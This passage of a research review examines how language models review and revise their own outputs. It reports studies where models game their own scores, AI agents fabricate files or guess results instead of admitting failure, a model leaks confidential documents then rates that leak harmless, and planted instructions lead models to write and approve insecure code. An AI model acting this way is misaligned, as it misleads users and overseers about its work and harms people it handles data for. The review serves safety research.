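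*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested such instructions without any draft. One test used questions that the text leaves open, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The right answer is that the reader can't tell, and a bias score measures how far a model's other answers follow stereotypes. Asking a model with 175 billion parameters to avoid stereotypes, and having it first reason about how to do so, cut its bias score by 84%.

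The same approach could also reverse a bias. In a test on law course admissions, the model favoured white students over Black students by 3% without the instruction, but favoured Black students by 7% with the instruction and reasoning. The paper calls this ability moral self-correction, although the model had no earlier answer to correct.

Later studies disagree about how far this ability goes. Ganguli and colleagues saw it emerge at 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when they correct themselves. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that performance stabilizes over several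 rounds. It attributes this to the repeated instruction, which keeps activating moral concepts inside the model. This again suggests that the instruction matters more than the draft.

A stricter test puts the principles in the prompt from the start, so that the first draft benefits from them too. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reflect* with one list of twelve principles and another of ten. The model wrote a draft, rated it from 1 to 5 on each principle, and criticised and rewrote it if any rating was below 3. GPT-4.1 then judged how often the drafts and the final replies violated a principle.

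| Model | Twelve principles: draft → final reply | Ten principles: draft → final reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

Violations fell in all six cases, so the second pass fixed some that stating the principles had not prevented. But many of these violations were probably harmless oversights. Bell and colleagues chose principles that the models' training had not covered, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. A missing parallel is easy to notice and add.

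When a model already follows the principles, revision has little to correct and can introduce new violations. On a short list of familiar principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), GPT-4.1 Mini's drafts had a violation rate of 0.27%. Reflect lowered it to 0.20%, but a version of Self-Refine adapted to the same principles raised it to 0.60%. If each rate covers 500 prompts and three principles, these are 4, 3 and 9 violations, so the differences could be due to chance. On the twelve unfamiliar principles, one round of the same Self-Refine variant cut the violation rate from 7.7% to 1.8%. It did better than Reflect there but used about twice as many tokens.

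Bell and colleagues also replaced "harmlessness" in the short list with "harmfulness". The replies became more combative, but the model still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. Its training outweighed the principle in the prompt. That was fortunate in this case, but a model whose training had made it harmful might resist a good principle in the same way.

Training on revised replies can also make self-review less effective. Bell and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 Mini on such replies improved its first drafts, but running the full Reflect procedure on the fine-tuned model could give worse results than running it on an ordinary one. They suggest that the model had learned to name the principles without fully following them, and that it then missed the violations when rating its own replies.

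Several of the same researchers later trained five open-weight models to draft, criticise and revise within a single response. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that on principles absent from the training data, a judge model preferred the trained models' responses to those from prompted reflection in 67% to 87% of comparisons. All five models also committed serious violations less often after training than when the prompt only listed the principles.

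On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a safety prompt reduced compliance, but training models to reflect did not by itself. With no principles in the prompt, models complied with 7.5% of requests both before and after the training. With a safety prompt, they complied with 2.5% before and 2.8% after. Oddly, a prompt that stated harmful principles also lowered compliance, to 3.1% before training and 1.9% after, perhaps because any mention of harm makes a refusal more likely.

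### Revising towards a score

A model that revises repeatedly needs a signal of whether the text is getting better. If that signal is the model's own score, revision can raise the score without improving the text. This is a form of reward hacking, which means doing well on a measure without achieving its purpose.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate sentences into English, then criticise and revise their translations ten times. They defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own text exceeds the true score. On a 25-point scale, with one graduate student's ratings standing in for the truth, the bias grew in all three models rated this way:

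| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. Its two revisions kept this error and mainly changed the wording around it. The model's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score began and ended at −11.

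Part of this growth follows from the procedure, which replaced the previous text only if the model scored the revision higher. Even an impartial judge makes random errors, and this rule tends to keep texts whose scores are too high. Xu and colleagues found that accurate outside feedback reduced the bias and led to real improvements, and that larger models were less biased.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that seeing the editing conversation can distort a model's judgement of its own revisions. They had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge while it edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. But when GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The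 gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

GPT-3.5 could judge the essays about as well as people did, but not in the conversation that produced them. A reviewer that doesn't see that conversation may avoid this part of the problem, even if it is the same model. GPT-4 showed less inflation. Both studies date from 2024, so neither covers current models.

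An outside measurement can also mislead if it captures only part of the goal. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) looked at agents that repeatedly rewrote code in response to test results. The measured score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to optimise programs for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts to optimise algorithms.

Security flaws in code are a useful test of self-correction because they can cause harm and a program can detect many of them. When models revise code repeatedly without such a program, they often make it less secure. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found more vulnerabilities in later versions than in early ones over sequences of ten revisions. Even when the prompt asked for better security, models often fixed obvious flaws while adding new ones. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) followed 96 sequences of revisions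 by GPT-4o and reports that security deteriorated at a rate of 28.6% under prompts that explicitly asked for secure code.

In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) gave five open-weight models the results of a security scanner after each attempt. The share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three revisions, with most of the gain in the first. External feedback helped, as it did when Tao and colleagues marked mathematics answers right or wrong. However, the same scanner supplied both the feedback and the final marks, so some revisions may only have removed the patterns it detects. The tasks also differed from those in the studies where security got worse, in which the models often had to add features or improve performance at the same time.

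### Judging and reporting its own conduct

Self-reflection can fail to correct a harmful draft if the model rates that draft as harmless. Khullar and colleagues also tested how models rate harmful actions taken in their own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes passed confidential documents to outsiders. It sometimes rated the risk of such a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 when shown it in a fresh conversation, but at 0 just after leaking the documents itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In another test, models wrote insecure code because of instructions planted in the files they were working on. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when it appeared as its own work.

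The high ratings in fresh conversations show that the leak was wrong by the model's own standards. These were lapses of judgement, and moving the draft out of the model's own turn corrected many of them. Letting the model reason for longer had no consistent effect. The bias was much weaker for most outputs written by other models or people, so an experiment that uses someone else's harmful text can make a model's self-review look more reliable than it is.

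*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes cases in which a reasoning model identifies content as harmful but still supplies it, with warnings attached. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking and using the result in logic puzzles.

A model's report on its own work can be false too. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents 200 tasks, some with broken tools or impossible instructions. Agents guessed at results, substituted other sources of information or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. Telling them not to deceive and relaxing the required answer format substantially reduced this behavior, but a significant portion remained.

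Developers' reports of real incidents are a different kind of evidence, comparable to case reports in medicine. If the logs of a run contradict the model's account of what it did, the report establishes that the account was false. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because it doesn't count the runs that went well. It also can't show how a model combines drafts, which would require comparing the model's outputs with and without them.

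### Harmful text already in view

Aggregation would be risky if one harmful draft made the final answer more harmful. The closest experiments on the effect of a single piece of text are in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave six models the first 200 words of reasoning from either a model that often complied with harmful requests or a safer one, and made them continue it. The table shows the percentage of replies to 313 harmful requests that GPT-4o judged safe. The first five models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

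| Model | No inserted reasoning | Unsafe start (from Qwen 1.5B) | Safer start (from Qwen 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

The unsafe start made every model less safe except its own source, which hardly changed. The safer start helped every model that was less safe than its source but harmed Qwen3-4B, which was already safer. A model that continued from its own reasoning ended up about as safe as it would have been anyway, because that reasoning was typical of it. By the same logic, showing a model one of its own typical drafts should change little, but showing it an unusually bad one could do harm. However, these models had to continue an unfinished line of thought, which influences a model more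 strongly than reading a complete draft it is invited to reject.

Models can learn to resist such a push. Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on harmful requests with unsafe starts and harmless requests with overcautious ones. The models earned a high reward only if they overrode the start. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. The models also became more helpful on harmless requests that they might wrongly refuse. Cheng and colleagues got a worse result when they trained a model to restart after a wrong draft, because the model became worse at using correct drafts.

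Harmful actions in the history can have the same effect as harmful text. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which the decision-maker had already taken three harmful steps, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. Each model then chose between two safe and two unsafe next steps, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. The study reports the percentage of choices that were unsafe.

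| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt adds that behaviour must stay consistent with the history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

With a neutral prompt, four of these models always returned to a safe course, so a history of unsafe steps does not by itself make the next decision unsafe. Adding one sentence that demanded consistency reversed this, but only in combination with that history. When all three earlier steps were safe, no model chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time. An aggregation prompt that tells a model to reuse the best parts of its drafts is milder than a demand for consistency, but it still directs the model towards what it has already written, and Rodríguez Salgado's results suggest that its exact wording could matter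 a great deal.

In longer exchanges, the influence of a model's own earlier replies is harder to separate from that of the user's requests. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models gave fewer safe replies as hostile conversations went on, even as the simulated user's messages generally became safer. This decline suggests that a model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely, but the earlier hostile requests were also still in the conversation.

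No study appears to have given a model several of its own drafts with a misaligned one among them. In the nearest experiment, the bad text came from another model. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied a system in which six models pass answers forward through two layers and a seventh writes the final response. On open-ended requests, the system's win rate against a GPT-4 model was 49.2%. Telling one of the six to argue for the opposite conclusion, with false evidence if needed, lowered the win rate to 37.9%.

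In the worst case reported, one such agent cut accuracy on reading-comprehension questions from 92.8% to 44.3%. The final model in that test could not see the passage, so it had to rely on the outputs of the other agents, each of which had seen only part of the text. Larger final models were more robust, though going from 70 to 405 billion parameters made little difference.

A model that reads its own drafts, by contrast, can see the original request, and nobody has told a draft to mislead it. But it may accept its own misaligned draft more readily than a deceptive answer from another source, because the draft meets its own standard. Wolf and colleagues also measured accuracy and preference, not harm. Researchers could test aggregation directly by building sets with zero, one or several harmful drafts, as Farmanfarmaian did with wrong answers, and comparing the results with fresh solves under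 the same safety instructions. An outside judge would have to assess harm, because a judge with the same fault as the model would miss the failures that matter most.
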